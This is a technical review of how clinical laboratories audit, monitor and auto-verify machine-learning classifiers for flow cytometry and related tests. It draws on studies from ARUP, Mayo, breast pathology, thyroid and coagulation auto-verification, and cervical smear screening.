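As in any audit, the laboratory should mix the two groups and hide the scores from the reviewers. Otherwise, reviewers may look less carefully at the low-scoring cases and miss the few errors that the estimate depends on.

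The random sample of low-scoring cases is also the most relevant to auto-verification, because those are the cases a laboratory would want to release without human review. Their error rate could be very different from the average for all negative reports.

### Measured yields in breast pathology

Xu and colleagues measured the yield of directed review in a real laboratory. Before breast surgery, pathologists test a needle biopsy for proteins that guide treatment, including the estrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and Ki67, a marker of dividing cells. The biopsy samples only a small part of the tumor, so some tumors that test negative on biopsy test positive in the tissue removed at surgery. BRAVE predicts the surgical result from the biopsy slide, and the proposed workflow sends negative biopsies with high scores for a second review.

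In a test on past cases, Xu and colleagues set the ER threshold so that BRAVE flagged 74 biopsies. Of these, 22 were positive at surgery, or one for every 3.4 reviews. They then fixed the thresholds and ran BRAVE silently on new patients. The published figures for these patients allow a comparison between the cases BRAVE flagged and a random selection.

| | ER | PR | Ki67 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biopsies first called negative | 19 | 27 | 16 |
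| Of these, positive at surgery | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Biopsies flagged by BRAVE | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Flagged biopsies that were positive at surgery | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Reviews per missed positive, BRAVE's choice | 8.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Reviews per missed positive, random choice | 19.0 | 6.8 | 2.0 |

BRAVE-directed review had its best yield for Ki67, at 2.2 reviews per missed positive, but random selection would have done slightly better, at 2.0. Half of the 16 negative Ki67 biopsies were positive at surgery, so almost any way of choosing them would have had a high yield. Xu and colleagues had set a low threshold for Ki67 to avoid missing positives, so BRAVE flagged 13 of the 16 biopsies. Two of the three it did not flag were among the eight missed positives.

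BRAVE did better than random selection for ER and PR, but the numbers are too small to be convincing. Eight ER biopsies chosen at random would have included the one missed positive 42% of the time. Five PR biopsies chosen at random would have included at least two of the four missed positives about 14% of the time.

The earlier ER test was larger, but BRAVE's advantage over random selection was small. The 74 flagged biopsies made up 35.7% of the cases and included 44% of the missed positives. These figures imply 50 missed positives among about 207 cases, so random selection would have needed about 4.1 reviews to find each missed positive, compared with 3.4 with BRAVE.

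As these comparisons show, the number of reviews per error is a poor measure of a classifier unless the overall error rate is also known. A more useful measure is the share of all errors in the reviewed group divided by the share of cases in that group. A ratio of 1 means the classifier did no better than chance. The ratio is 14 in the invented example (70% of the errors in 5% of the cases), 2.7 for PR, 2.4 for ER in new patients and 0.9 for Ki67.

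The yields in the breast study are also best-case figures. BRAVE ran silently, so no pathologist re-reviewed the flagged biopsies. Xu and colleagues counted a flagged case as "rescued" if the surgical specimen was positive. In some of these cases, the needle may have sampled a part of the tumor that was negative, so a second review of the biopsy would not have changed the result. This is less of a problem for reported misses in flow cytometry, where the abnormal cells are by definition detectable in the data.

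### No direct comparison in flow cytometry

A search found no study that compared random and classifier-directed review on the same flow cytometry cases. The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* guideline addresses a similar question for tissue and cytology cases, which is whether targeted review detects more errors than random review or no review.

ARUP and Mayo have each published results for only one of the two methods, random sampling or classifier-directed review. Zuromski and colleagues did not include a random sample in their audit of ARUP's classifier. Their examination of the 13 apparent false positives amounts to a directed review of only about 1 in 670 samples, and it found no missed leukemia.

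ARUP could review cases further down the list, but it is unclear how far the scores would remain useful. In validation, most AML-negative samples scored close to zero, so the order of cases near the bottom may be mostly noise. A little evidence suggests that small differences matter. One sample in ARUP's repeatability study was officially negative but close to the cutoff for AML, and its scores, though near zero, were slightly higher than those of the other negative samples.

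At Mayo, the network's many false alarms limit the benefit of directed review. The obvious cases to re-read are those that the network called positive and the technologist changed to negative. There were about 170 in six months, roughly 38% of all negative reports. Even if they included every missed case, re-reading them would find only about 2.6 times as many errors per case as random sampling. To do better, Mayo would have to rank the 170 cases, perhaps by how many cells the network had labeled as cancer before the technologist's correction.

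A direct comparison would be fairly simple to run. A laboratory could score 10,000 negative reports with the classifier, then have reviewers re-read the 500 highest-scoring reports and a random 500 without knowing which were which. If they found 14 missed cases in the high-scoring group and one in the random group, that would show that the classifier was better at finding them. A split of five to one would be inconclusive, because two equally good methods would produce a split at least that favorable to the classifier about 11% of the time.

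At its volume, ARUP would accumulate 10,000 AML-negative samples in about ten months. Mayo's CLL test produces fewer than 900 negative reports a year, so Mayo would need more than 11 years to collect as many, or several partner laboratories with similar tests.

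## Detecting drift, instrument faults and unfamiliar samples

Mayo's random re-reading takes six months to pass or fail one batch of negative reports. A failing laser can disrupt a classifier's results within days, so a laboratory also needs faster checks. Most of these examine the classifier's input data or output scores, so the laboratory can run them before anyone has established the correct diagnosis.

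Seheult and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the input data change, perhaps because an instrument ages or the laboratory opens a new lot of antibody. In concept drift, the data stay the same but their relation to the diagnosis changes. For example, Thrun and colleagues point out that the World Health Organization removed B-prolymphocytic leukemia from its classification in 2022, and that doctors now regard prolymphocytic leukemia as a progression of CLL. A classifier trained on the old labels would keep reporting the old diagnosis, with no change in the cell measurements to reveal the error.

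Different failures need different checks.

| Failure | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|
| The software or a workstation's settings change | Processing the same stored file every day |
| A laser weakens or a reagent changes | Tracking the signals from patient samples on each instrument |
| One sample is unlike the training cases | Comparing each sample with the training data |
| The rules for a diagnosis change | Comparing the classifier's calls with new reports |
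| The classifier and the readers miss the same cancers | Re-reading a random sample of negative reports |

### Ten months of live use at ARUP

The sensitivity of ARUP's AML classifier fell from 77% in validation to 69% in live use. Its specificity was almost unchanged, at 99.8% in validation and 99.9% in live use, so monitoring only false positives would have missed the drop in sensitivity.

The drop in sensitivity may not be real. The validation set had 113 leukemias and the live period had more than 300, so a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the classifier's true sensitivity had not changed. Zuromski and colleagues also split the live results by month and found no clear trend, which is evidence against a steady decline. The live cases may have included more poor samples or more blast counts near the 15% cutoff.

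ARUP's dashboard plots sensitivity, specificity, both predictive values and F1 every week, but the laboratory sees only about eight leukemias a week. If the true sensitivity is 69%, the classifier will catch half of them or fewer in about one week in five by chance. A fall in sensitivity to 50% would take about a month to distinguish from chance variation, and a fall to 60% about three months.

The weekly figures also depend on labels that arrive late. A case has no label until the pathologist signs the report and the language model processes it. A reviewer may correct that label later. The dashboard uses the reviewed label if there is one and the language model's label otherwise, so a past week's sensitivity can change.

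A second plot avoids this delay because it needs no labels. It shows the daily average of the classifier's positive predictions, with lines at the 5th and 95th percentiles, much like the charts laboratories use to track control samples. The average is noisy because ARUP sees only about one leukemia a day, and a shift in it could come from a change in either the classifier or the patients.

### The CD45 fault of May 2024

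In early May 2024, the classifier's F1 score fell noticeably around the time lasers failed on two of ARUP's five cytometers. Zuromski and colleagues compared the average signal from each marker with the weekly F1 score. The signals for CD33, CD34, CD45 and CD117 had all dropped, but of these four, only the change in CD45 tracked the F1 score.

CD45 is a plausible cause of the errors because it is in all three tubes, so a weaker signal distorts all three grids that the classifier uses. The prototypes on each grid are fixed, so if every cell's CD45 signal drops, the software will assign some normal cells to squares meant for dimmer cells, and blasts are typically dim for CD45. A technologist who saw the whole plot shift could move the gates to match, but the classifier has no such step. However, several signals fell together in this single episode, so it doesn't prove that CD45 caused the errors.

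ARUP took the two instruments out of service and repaired them. But the decline in CD45 also appeared in samples that were within the manufacturer's control limits, so an instrument can pass its routine checks while its data drift away from the data the classifier was trained on. Limits that are tight enough for a person who adjusts the gates may be too loose for software that does not adjust.

ARUP's repeatability study had shown little sign of this. Scores were consistent across three or four cytometers, and Zuromski and colleagues concluded that variation in laboratory handling had no significant effect on the classifier. But the study used only eight samples, nearly all of which scored close to 0 or 1, and it covered ordinary variation between instruments rather than a fault. A laboratory could easily test the effect of a fault by lowering the CD45 values in stored files by 5%, 10% and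 20%, rescoring them and counting how many leukemias drop below the threshold.

Signals also drift when no laser has failed. *Superior precision of clinical predictions after CD3-relativisation to align flow cytometry data* reports that marker intensities on T cells differed between cytometers and drifted over 12 months. Controls stained with a single antibody showed similar changes, which suggests that differences between patients were not the main cause.

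To catch a fault like ARUP's early, a laboratory could chart each instrument's average CD45 signal every day. Pooling data from all the instruments would hide much of the problem. If one of five cytometers with equal workloads lost 20% of its signal, the overall average would fall by only 4%.

When a signal falls, staff need to know whether to call an engineer or replace a reagent. *An optimized spectral flow cytometry pipeline for longitudinal blood leukocyte immunophenotyping* describes a 12-month study that used complementary checks to distinguish instrument faults from reagent problems. For instance, fluorescent beads need no antibodies, so if their signal holds steady while stained cells become dimmer, the reagent or the staining is the likelier cause. Some reagent problems are avoidable, and *A PBMC-based proof-of-principle framework for fit-for-purpose validation of flow cytometry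 assays* recommends testing each new lot of research-grade reagent before routine use.

Correcting the data is harder than detecting the fault. Zuromski and colleagues note that the established normalization methods work on batches of samples, which limits their use in a laboratory that scores each case as it arrives. They are exploring other types of classifier that might tolerate drift better. Retraining is slow at ARUP Laboratories because the laboratory validates every new version of a model before use. Seheult and colleagues say it is still unclear whether retraining can reverse a decline in performance.

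### Mayo's test file and drift score

At the start of each user's shift, Mayo's system runs a prepared test file through the whole CLL workflow, from the network's labels to the saved result. It then calculates a hash of the output, a short code that almost any change to the output would alter, and compares it with the hash recorded during validation. A mismatch means the software or workstation is not behaving as it did during validation, and staff can fix the problem before analyzing patient samples.

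The test file never passes through a cytometer, so this check would not detect a weak laser or a bad reagent. To catch those problems, Mayo computes a drift score for every patient sample.

The score uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the main patterns in how a set of measurements vary together. Mayo keeps enough patterns, or components, to account for about 65% of the variance in its training data. For each of 10,000 randomly chosen events, the software reduces the measurements to those components and then rebuilds the measurements from them. If *x* is the list of an event's standardized measurements and the columns of *W* are the components, the rebuilt list is

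x̂ = *W* *W*ᵀ *x*,

and the reconstruction error is the distance between the two lists:

error = √[(*x*₁ − x̂₁)² + (*x*₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (*x*ₚ − x̂ₚ)²],

where *p* is the number of measurements. The error is small when the measurements combine in familiar ways. It can be large for an unfamiliar combination even if each measurement is normal on its own.

Mayo set its limits at 0.4147 and 1.7589, three standard deviations on either side of the training average. The average was therefore about 1.09 and the standard deviation about 0.22. A sample outside the limits triggers an alert, but Mayo declares drift only if at least five samples on the same calendar day are all above the upper limit or all below the lower one. No day met this rule in the first six months, from May to November 2024.

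That result rules out only a very large shift. Mayo ran 874 samples in those six months, or about seven per weekday, so five would be most of a day's samples. If a new reagent raised every sample's score by two standard deviations, and the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of samples would cross the upper limit. Five would cross it on the same day less than once every two years.

Someone watching the dashboard would probably notice such a shift anyway, because alerts would rise from about one a week to one a day. Mayo could also add a formal limit on the daily average. The average of seven scores varies much less than a single score, so the same shift would move the average more than five of its standard deviations from normal.

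Mayo also plots over time how well the network's event labels agree with the technologist's corrections. The corrected labels are ready as soon as the technologist finishes, much sooner than ARUP's. However, Mayo has not set a level of disagreement that requires action.

### An unusual sample or a drifting process

Of the 874 samples, 26 (3.0%) triggered an alert, all by exceeding the upper limit. If the values were normally distributed, only about one sample would exceed that limit by chance. Seheult and colleagues investigated all 26.

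| Cause of the alert | Samples |
|---|---:|
| CLL making up more than 40% of cells | 17 |
| CD5-negative B-cell disorder | 4 |
| Mantle cell lymphoma | 3 |
| Other unusual markers | 2 |

The process had not drifted in any of these cases. Mayo had trained its network mainly on samples from patients with little disease left after treatment, so a sample full of CLL differed from most of the training data. The 17 samples of this kind had scores from 1.85 to 3.99, and the highest was about 13 standard deviations above the training average.

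An unusual sample and a drifting process can trigger the same alert but call for different responses. If a sample is unusual, an expert should read that case closely, and the laboratory can keep using the network for the others. If the process is drifting, the laboratory should stop relying on the network, find the cause and re-read the cases the network has processed since the problem began. The right fix depends on the cause, because retraining on a few unusual samples would not repair a laser and recalibrating the cytometer would not help the network recognize mantle cell lymphoma.

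Most of Mayo's alerts concerned cancers that a technologist would be unlikely to miss. The drift score is much less useful for small populations. If it is an average over events, cancer cells that make up 40% of a typical sample would need errors only about 1.7 higher than the other cells to trigger an alert. If they made up 0.1%, they would need errors about 670 higher, which is unrealistic. Mayo's test can quantify disease down to one-fiftieth of that 0.1% level.

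In the published counts, five of the 13 positive cases that the network missed were CD5-negative disorders. Only four of the 26 alerts were for such disorders, so at least one of these five unusual cases raised no alert.

### Clotted, diluted and cell-poor samples

Poor collection or handling can also make a sample unreliable. Six of the 26 leukemias that ARUP's classifier missed in validation were in samples that were clotted, diluted, short of cells or otherwise suboptimal. Readers can also calculate the classifier's sensitivity on such samples from the percentages that Zuromski and colleagues published.

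| | AML cases | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adequate samples | 104 | 84 | 81% |
| Poor samples | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| All samples | 113 | 87 | 77% |

Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance. A low score from a poor sample is therefore weak evidence that the patient doesn't have leukemia.

A clot traps cells, so those left in the liquid may not represent the sample. Dilution with blood lowers the proportion of blasts. If a marrow with 20% blasts mixes with an equal number of normal blood cells, the proportion falls to 10%, which is below ARUP's cutoff. A diluted sample can still supply the full 250,000 events, so a minimum event count would not catch it.

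A shortage of cells matters most in tests for residual disease. If a sample for Mayo's test yields only 200,000 events instead of a million, the cutoff of 20 abnormal cells rises from 0.002% of events to 0.01%. A patient with 0.005% residual disease would then have about ten cancer cells in the data and probably get a negative result. The laboratory should report the lowest level of disease it could have detected in that sample. Cells left in the machine from the previous sample can cause a false positive, and *A PBMC-based proof-of-principle framework for fit-for-purpose validation of flow cytometry assays* found that rare populations are more vulnerable to this carryover.

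FlowXAI, the committee of rule-based classifiers for B-cell lymphoma, includes an automatic check for atypical samples called Tile Mining. It divides every possible two-marker plot into nine rectangles and records the share of events in each. Eleven measurements give 55 plots and 495 rectangles. The software flags a sample if its shares differ too much, on average, from those of a typical sample. Thrun and colleagues had experts inspect 100 randomly chosen flagged samples, and the experts agreed that 96 had technical or biological changes that would interfere with a reliable reading. This result does not measure how many poor samples the software missed.

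Tile Mining can't distinguish a spoiled sample from a rare lymphoma, so Thrun and colleagues recommend that a person review the flagged samples. This could add a lot of work, since Tile Mining flagged 121 of 638 samples (19%) in a second dataset, from Marburg. Many of these may have been usable, because FlowXAI was still 98% accurate on the flagged samples that it rated "confident".

### Systems that report their own reliability

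FlowXAI's ratings of "confident", "probable" and "challenging" are another way to set cases aside. In the Marburg data, Thrun and colleagues measured how well FlowXAI separated lymphoma from normal samples at each rating, excluding the samples that Tile Mining had flagged. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Rating | Share of cases | Accuracy | Share of all errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
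| Confident | 57% | 99% | 7% |
| Probable | 31% | 89% | 44% |
| Challenging | 12% | 69% | 48% |

A laboratory that sent only the challenging cases to a reader would remove almost half of the errors, and accuracy on the rest would be about 95%. To reach 99%, it would have to set aside 43% of cases. Each round of testing had 317 samples, so 99% accuracy means about two errors among 180 confident cases. On the larger Munich data, 94.3% of the confident diagnoses were correct.

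Thrun and colleagues trained FlowXAI from scratch on Marburg samples, so the results don't show how an already trained system would perform on unfamiliar data. They also didn't specifically test the effects of fluorescence drift, new reagent lots or differences between instruments. A weak laser could cause several of FlowXAI's rule-based classifiers to make the same error, and the system might then give a wrong classification with high confidence.

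CytoVI instead tries to remove technical differences before anyone interprets the cells. Researchers at the University Medical Center Freiburg and Israel's Weizmann Institute published it in *Nature Methods* on September 30, 2026, according to idw's *KI-Modell soll Blutkrebs-Diagnostik deutlich erleichtern* (2026). According to the software's documentation, scvi-tools' *CytoVI*, a neural network describes each cell with a short list of numbers meant to capture its biology and keeps a separate label for the cell's batch. It then estimates how the cell would have looked in every batch and averages the results.

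The correction depends on the batch labels. If a laser weakens halfway through a day's run and all the samples carry the same label, the software can't use the labels to separate the later samples from the earlier ones.

CytoVI's results closely matched manual analysis on routine CLL data, and each analysis comes with a measure of reliability so that doctors can check doubtful ones. lifePR's copy of the press release does not give the share of cases that would need checking or the accuracy on the rest. It says that finding very small numbers of cancer cells, for example after treatment, remains difficult.

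Researchers have tried giving a classifier for residual myeloma information about sample quality, including the number of events and the stability of the run, along with the cell markers. In a 2026 test on 125 samples from one center, the classifier had one threshold for ruling disease out and a higher one for ruling it in, so a laboratory could send the cases in between to a reader. Sensitivity at the lower threshold was 96%, so the classifier would have cleared about 1 in 25 patients with residual disease. The share of cases between the thresholds is unpublished.

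A classifier's own confidence is least trustworthy when the data have shifted, which is exactly when a laboratory most needs a warning. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) therefore proposes a check that runs before the classifier and ignores its confidence. The method describes each sample as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters of cells and measures how far that mixture is from the training data. For two distributions *P* and *Q*, the Jeffreys divergence is

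*J*(*P*, *Q*) = KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) + KL(*Q* ‖ *P*),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the second distribution stands in for the first. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they separate. If it passes a threshold, the system declines to classify the sample.

The researchers tested this on a frozen classifier that predicts NPM1 mutations from flow cytometry data, and found that distance from the training data was associated with the classifier's error rate. They set the distance threshold using part of the test cohort, so a laboratory using the method would need some of its own cases to set its own threshold.

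## Test results that laboratories already release without a reader

If software declines to classify a sample, a person has to read it. Chemistry laboratories have long divided their work this way, with software releasing the results that pass a set of rules and technologists reviewing the rest. Health authorities in the US and England have also let laboratories use software to file some cervical smears as negative without a person looking at them. The smears are the closer precedent for flow cytometry because the smear software screens for disease, while the chemistry rules mainly catch faulty numbers.

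### The rules for a thyroid test

The general guideline for auto-verification is *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (Neeley, 2006), usually called AUTO10, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI). Its published table of contents lists chapters on designing, suspending, validating and periodically revalidating the rules. CLSI's companion guideline, *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (2025), covers fields such as chemistry, coagulation, hematology and urinalysis, but flow cytometry is not among the examples in its summary.

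A hospital laboratory in Beijing followed these guidelines when it automated its thyroid panel, as Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*. The panel measures TSH, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid gland, and four forms of the hormones that the thyroid makes in response. The software releases a result only if it passes five kinds of check:

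- **Quality control.** The day's control samples must give the expected values. If they don't, the software holds the patients' results.
- **Instrument flags.** The analyzer must not have reported a problem such as a clot, too little sample or an expired reagent.
- **Earlier results.** The value must not have changed too much since the patient's last test. Laboratories call this a delta check.
- **Limits.** The value must fall within a preset range.
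- **Logic.** The five results must make sense together. Low TSH with low thyroid hormones, for example, goes to a technologist, because TSH normally rises when the thyroid hormones fall.

For the delta check, Gao and colleagues calculated how far apart two results from a stable patient could plausibly be. This limit, the reference change value, is

RCV = √2 × 1.96 × √(CVₐ² + CVᵢ²),

where CVₐ is the variation that comes from the measurement and CVᵢ is the natural variation within one person, both as percentages. The factor of 1.96 gives 95% coverage, and √2 allows for the variation in both results. For TSH, the two percentages are 7.1 and 21.2, which gives a limit of 62%. A patient whose TSH was 2.0 last month would pass at 3.0, a rise of 50%, but a technologist would review a result of 3.5, a rise of 75%. The software uses an earlier result only if it is at most 60 days old, so this check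 does nothing for new patients.

The laboratory's normal range for TSH is 0.38 to 4.34, but the software's preset range for releasing results was 0.151 to 8.456, so an abnormal TSH of 7 could go out unread. For T3, a thyroid hormone, the preset range was narrower than the normal one, so the software could hold a normal result. The rules check only whether a result is plausible, and the patient's doctor interprets it.

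### No errors in 151 re-reads

Before the trial, Gao and colleagues ran 503 simulated cases through the software. It passed the 196 with normal thyroid function and held the other 307, as intended.

Gao and colleagues then tried the software for five days on 5,913 real specimens, of which 4,540 (76.8%) passed. Two senior technologists re-read 151 of the passed results, about one in 30, and found none that the software should have held. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 2%, or about 90 of the 4,540. The study's methods called for senior technologists to review every result in the trial, but the paper reports findings only for the sample. A review of all 4,540 that found no errors would have lowered the upper limit to about 1 in 1,500.

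The laboratory then used the system for three months on 57,488 specimens and released 43,224 of them (75.2%) automatically. This live period was far larger than the trial, but it provides almost no evidence about wrongly released results, because the published re-checks cover only specimens that the system held. An error rate of 2% would mean about 850 wrong results among those released. The real number is probably much smaller, since a faulty result would have to pass all five checks, but the study doesn't establish that.

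The benefit is clearer. After the laboratory relaxed some limits that were holding too many results for review, 77.8% passed auto-verification and the median turnaround time fell from 122 minutes to 89.

### A month of reading every case

*Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2019) reports a stronger test of a Shenyang laboratory's rules for blood-clotting tests. In May 2017, the software ran on separate computers while a technologist and a specialist checked every case as usual. The software would have released 10,828 of 13,949 samples, including five that the reviewers would have held.

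All five samples probably contained a small clot that the instrument had not detected. Every measurement was within its own limit, but the blood was slow to clot and low in fibrinogen, the protein that forms clots. The laboratory added a rule to hold samples with this combination. In June, the reviewers again checked everything and found no errors among the 11,257 samples that passed. At May's error rate, the probability of finding no errors would be less than 1%, so the new rule very likely worked.

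If the laboratory had re-read only one in 30 of the passed samples, as in Beijing, it would have had about a 16% chance of finding any of the five, and would probably have started automatic release without the extra rule. June's result puts the error rate below about 1 in 3,750. Establishing that limit took two people a month of full-time checking alongside the software. The laboratory then began releasing results automatically, and about 79% of 83,699 samples passed over the next six months.

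Loosening the rules to pass more results can let more errors through. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared two sets of chemistry rules on 20,996 reports from 20 Chinese hospitals. An expert panel judged that a person should have reviewed 1,808 of the reports.

| | Older rules | Newer rules |
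|---|---:|---:|
| Reports passed | 49.5% | 73.9% |
| Passed reports that experts would have held | 203 | 442 |
| Share of the 1,808 that passed | 11% | 24% |
| NPV | 98% | 97% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the newer rules as comparably effective, which is true by NPV, but the newer rules let through more than twice as many doubtful reports. As with ARUP's leukemia classifier, the NPV changed little because most reports had nothing wrong with them. The figure of 442 is an upper estimate of the harmful errors, because an expert may want to look at a report whose result is correct.

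### Machine learning for blood counts

All of these systems use rules that people wrote. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* tested whether machine learning could do better on complete blood counts at a Thai hospital. The researchers collected 63,201 counts from 2024. They classed almost a third as needing review, meaning that the sample contained immature white cells, atypical white cells or clumped platelets, or that the analyzer's percentages of each white-cell type differed too much from a manual count.

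They trained several models on 80% of the counts and tested them on the other 12,641. The best was a set of gradient-boosted trees, the same general method as ARUP's classifier. The approximate counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

| | Hospital's rules | Model, 97.5% sensitivity | Model, 95% sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Counts released | 4,400 | 6,100 | 7,300 |
| Released counts that needed review | 430 | 97 | 190 |
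| Errors per released count | 1 in 10 | 1 in 63 | 1 in 38 |

At the stricter setting, the model would have released more counts than the rules and made less than a quarter as many errors, but the rules were weak. The model's sensitivity in the test was 97.52%, so close to the 97.5% target that the researchers may have set the threshold on the test cases, and the model might do worse on new counts.

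A bigger problem for leukemia is that the study doesn't break down the errors by cause. Nearly all the counts that needed review had a disagreement over white-cell percentages, which can be fairly minor. Only 358 of the 63,201 counts contained blasts. If the test set had a proportional share, it would include about 72 of them, and a model that missed all 72 and nothing else would still have a sensitivity of 98%. The overall sensitivity therefore can't show whether the model would release a blood count from a patient with acute leukemia.

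The hospital had not put the model into use. The model also had no delta check, because it could not handle patients without an earlier result. Simple rules skip the check for these patients.

### Re-reading negative cervical smears

In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a cytotechnologist looks through a microscope for abnormal cells from the cervix. Most smears are negative, and a slide can hold a few abnormal cells among many normal ones. The task is much like searching a flow cytometry file for residual disease.

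US federal laboratory rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, require a supervisor or experienced cytotechnologist to re-read at least 10% of the smear cases that cytotechnologists have called negative. The laboratory selects cases at random but must include some from patients at higher risk of cervical cancer. It must finish the second reading before it reports those results. Mayo re-reads a larger share of its negative CLL cases, about 19%, but only after it has released the reports.

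When a patient has a new high-grade lesion or cancer, the same rules require the laboratory to re-read all of her negative smears from the previous five years that it still has. If it finds an error that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and correct the report. This review can find missed cases that random sampling did not catch, but only after the disease has become apparent. The rules also limit each person to 100 slides a day to guard against fatigue.

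### AutoPap, from second reader to first

A random 10% of negative smears contains only about a tenth of the missed cases. NeoPath built AutoPap to choose the slides for re-reading instead of selecting them at random. According to FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996), the agency approved it on September 29, 1995, only for smears that a person had already read as normal. In this role, the device could only add to human review, and it did not replace the separate re-reading of smears from high-risk patients.

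NeoPath also wanted AutoPap to read smears first and file some without a human reading them. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reported that an FDA advisory panel voted against this in September 1996 and asked for prospective studies comparing the device with ordinary review. NeoPath later presented data on about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories in which AutoPap reduced both false negatives and false positives. The two figures may refer to different sets of slides.

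In January 1998, the panel recommended approval by 8 votes to 0, with conditions, The Gray Sheet reported. The FDA approved the new use on May 5. The terms, which beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* reproduces, were fairly narrow:

- AutoPap could mark up to 25% of the slides it processed as needing no further review.
- It had to select at least 15% for a second manual review.
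- Laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated as high risk.
- It could process only conventional smears, in which the clinician spreads the cells directly on the glass.

Under the approval, laboratories could thus release some results without a reader, while the slides most likely to be abnormal received extra reading. It didn't cover slides prepared from cells in liquid until 2001, when the FDA approved one such type, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*. A rival device, PAPNET, had also won approval for re-reading negative smears, but its maker later withdrew it from the US market.

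### The Manchester trial

AutoPap later became FocalPoint, which belongs to the medical device company BD. The best independent evidence on its "no further review" option comes from *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a British trial that included smears from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester, nearly all aged 25 to 64. Laboratories read 48,271 of the smears twice, once manually and once with an automated system, and doctors acted on the worse result. Researchers could therefore see what a person found on slides that the automated system would have excluded from human review.

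FocalPoint marked 22% of slides as needing no further review. Those slides accounted for 3.1% of the cases of CIN2+ (moderate or severe precancerous changes, or cancer). A random 22% of slides would have contained about 22% of the cases, so the risk in the slides FocalPoint selected was about one-seventh of the average.

About 1.5% of the women in the group read both ways had CIN2+. If the rate was the same among the women whose slides went through FocalPoint, about 1 in 500 of the slides it cleared came from a woman with CIN2+. This estimate is rough because the 3.1% represents at most 22 women. Only 707 women in the group read both ways had CIN2+, and some of their slides went through a different system. The trial also could not detect disease that both readings missed, because women with two negative readings did not go on to have their cervix examined.

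Screening worked less well when the automated system picked out the most suspicious areas of a slide and a person viewed them. This method detected 8% fewer cases of CIN2+ than manual reading (95% confidence interval 5% to 15%). In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the abnormal cells to the reader, who failed to recognize them. Readers got through 60% to 80% more slides a day but generally found the work more monotonous and preferred manual reading.

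Kitchener and colleagues recommended against the assisted mode and called the "no further review" option very reliable. Their findings count against the common assumption that keeping a person in the loop is always safer. But the machine cleared only the easiest fifth of the slides, while the assisted readers also had to handle the difficult ones.

England's screening program approved the "no further review" option soon afterward, according to a supplier's announcement in LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (2011).

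### Fewer smears to clear

Screening programs have since found another way to avoid reading normal smears. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer, so a laboratory can test for the virus first. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme* describes how the Netherlands now does this and reads smears only from women who test positive. This removes most of the easy negative cases before microscopy. The remaining smears come from women at higher risk, so the error rate from Manchester would not apply to them.

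BD still advertises the option to skip human review of the 25% of slides with the lowest risk. Other systems involve a person in every case. With the ThinPrep Imaging System, someone must look at selected areas of each slide, according to FDA documents. The newer Genius system uses deep learning to choose a gallery of 30 images, which a reader can expand to 60.

Cantley, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening*, had nine readers review the same 319 cases with Genius and with a microscope, at least two weeks apart. Their readings matched the original diagnosis in 62% of cases with Genius and 56% with the microscope. Each reading took an average of 3.2 minutes with Genius and 5.9 with the microscope. A laboratory can therefore save much of the time it would save by leaving slides unread while still having a person look at each one, just as Mayo's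 technologists save time by correcting labels.

A Chinese study of 0.7 million women, *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, suggests that software could exclude most normal smears. Cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the smears that the AI called normal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most screening smears are normal anyway, and there could still be several thousand disagreements in a program of that size.

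### Thyroid tests, smears and flow cytometry

Flow cytometry differs from both precedents in ways that make an unread result riskier.

| | Thyroid panel | Cervical smear | Leukemia and lymphoma panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Five numbers | A category, such as "negative" | A written interpretation |
| How common disease is | About 15% of Chinese adults have abnormal thyroid function | 1.5% had CIN2+ in Manchester | 3.3% had AML at ARUP, plus other cancers |
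| Likely cost of a miss | A wrong dose or a delayed diagnosis | A precancer goes untreated | Treatment for cancer starts late |
| Next chance to find it | Often within two months | The next screening round, usually years later | No scheduled repeat for a first diagnosis |

The difference in output matters most for the chemistry precedent. Gao and colleagues treat interpreting thyroid results as a separate, harder problem that their software does not attempt, but a normal flow cytometry report is itself an interpretation. Rules like theirs could confirm that a tube had enough events or that the controls were in range, but not that a B-cell population was healthy. The two automated flow assays that the FDA has cleared are much closer to a thyroid test because they produce cell counts.

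Cervical smears are a closer match for flow cytometry, since a negative result is a judgment about disease. But precancerous changes in the cervix usually take years to become cancer, so the next round of screening can often catch what the last one missed. Some lymphomas also grow slowly enough to be caught later. Acute leukemia, however, can become life-threatening within weeks, and a false "normal" might lead a doctor to look for another explanation. The patient's worsening blood counts would probably prompt more tests, though perhaps after a dangerous delay.

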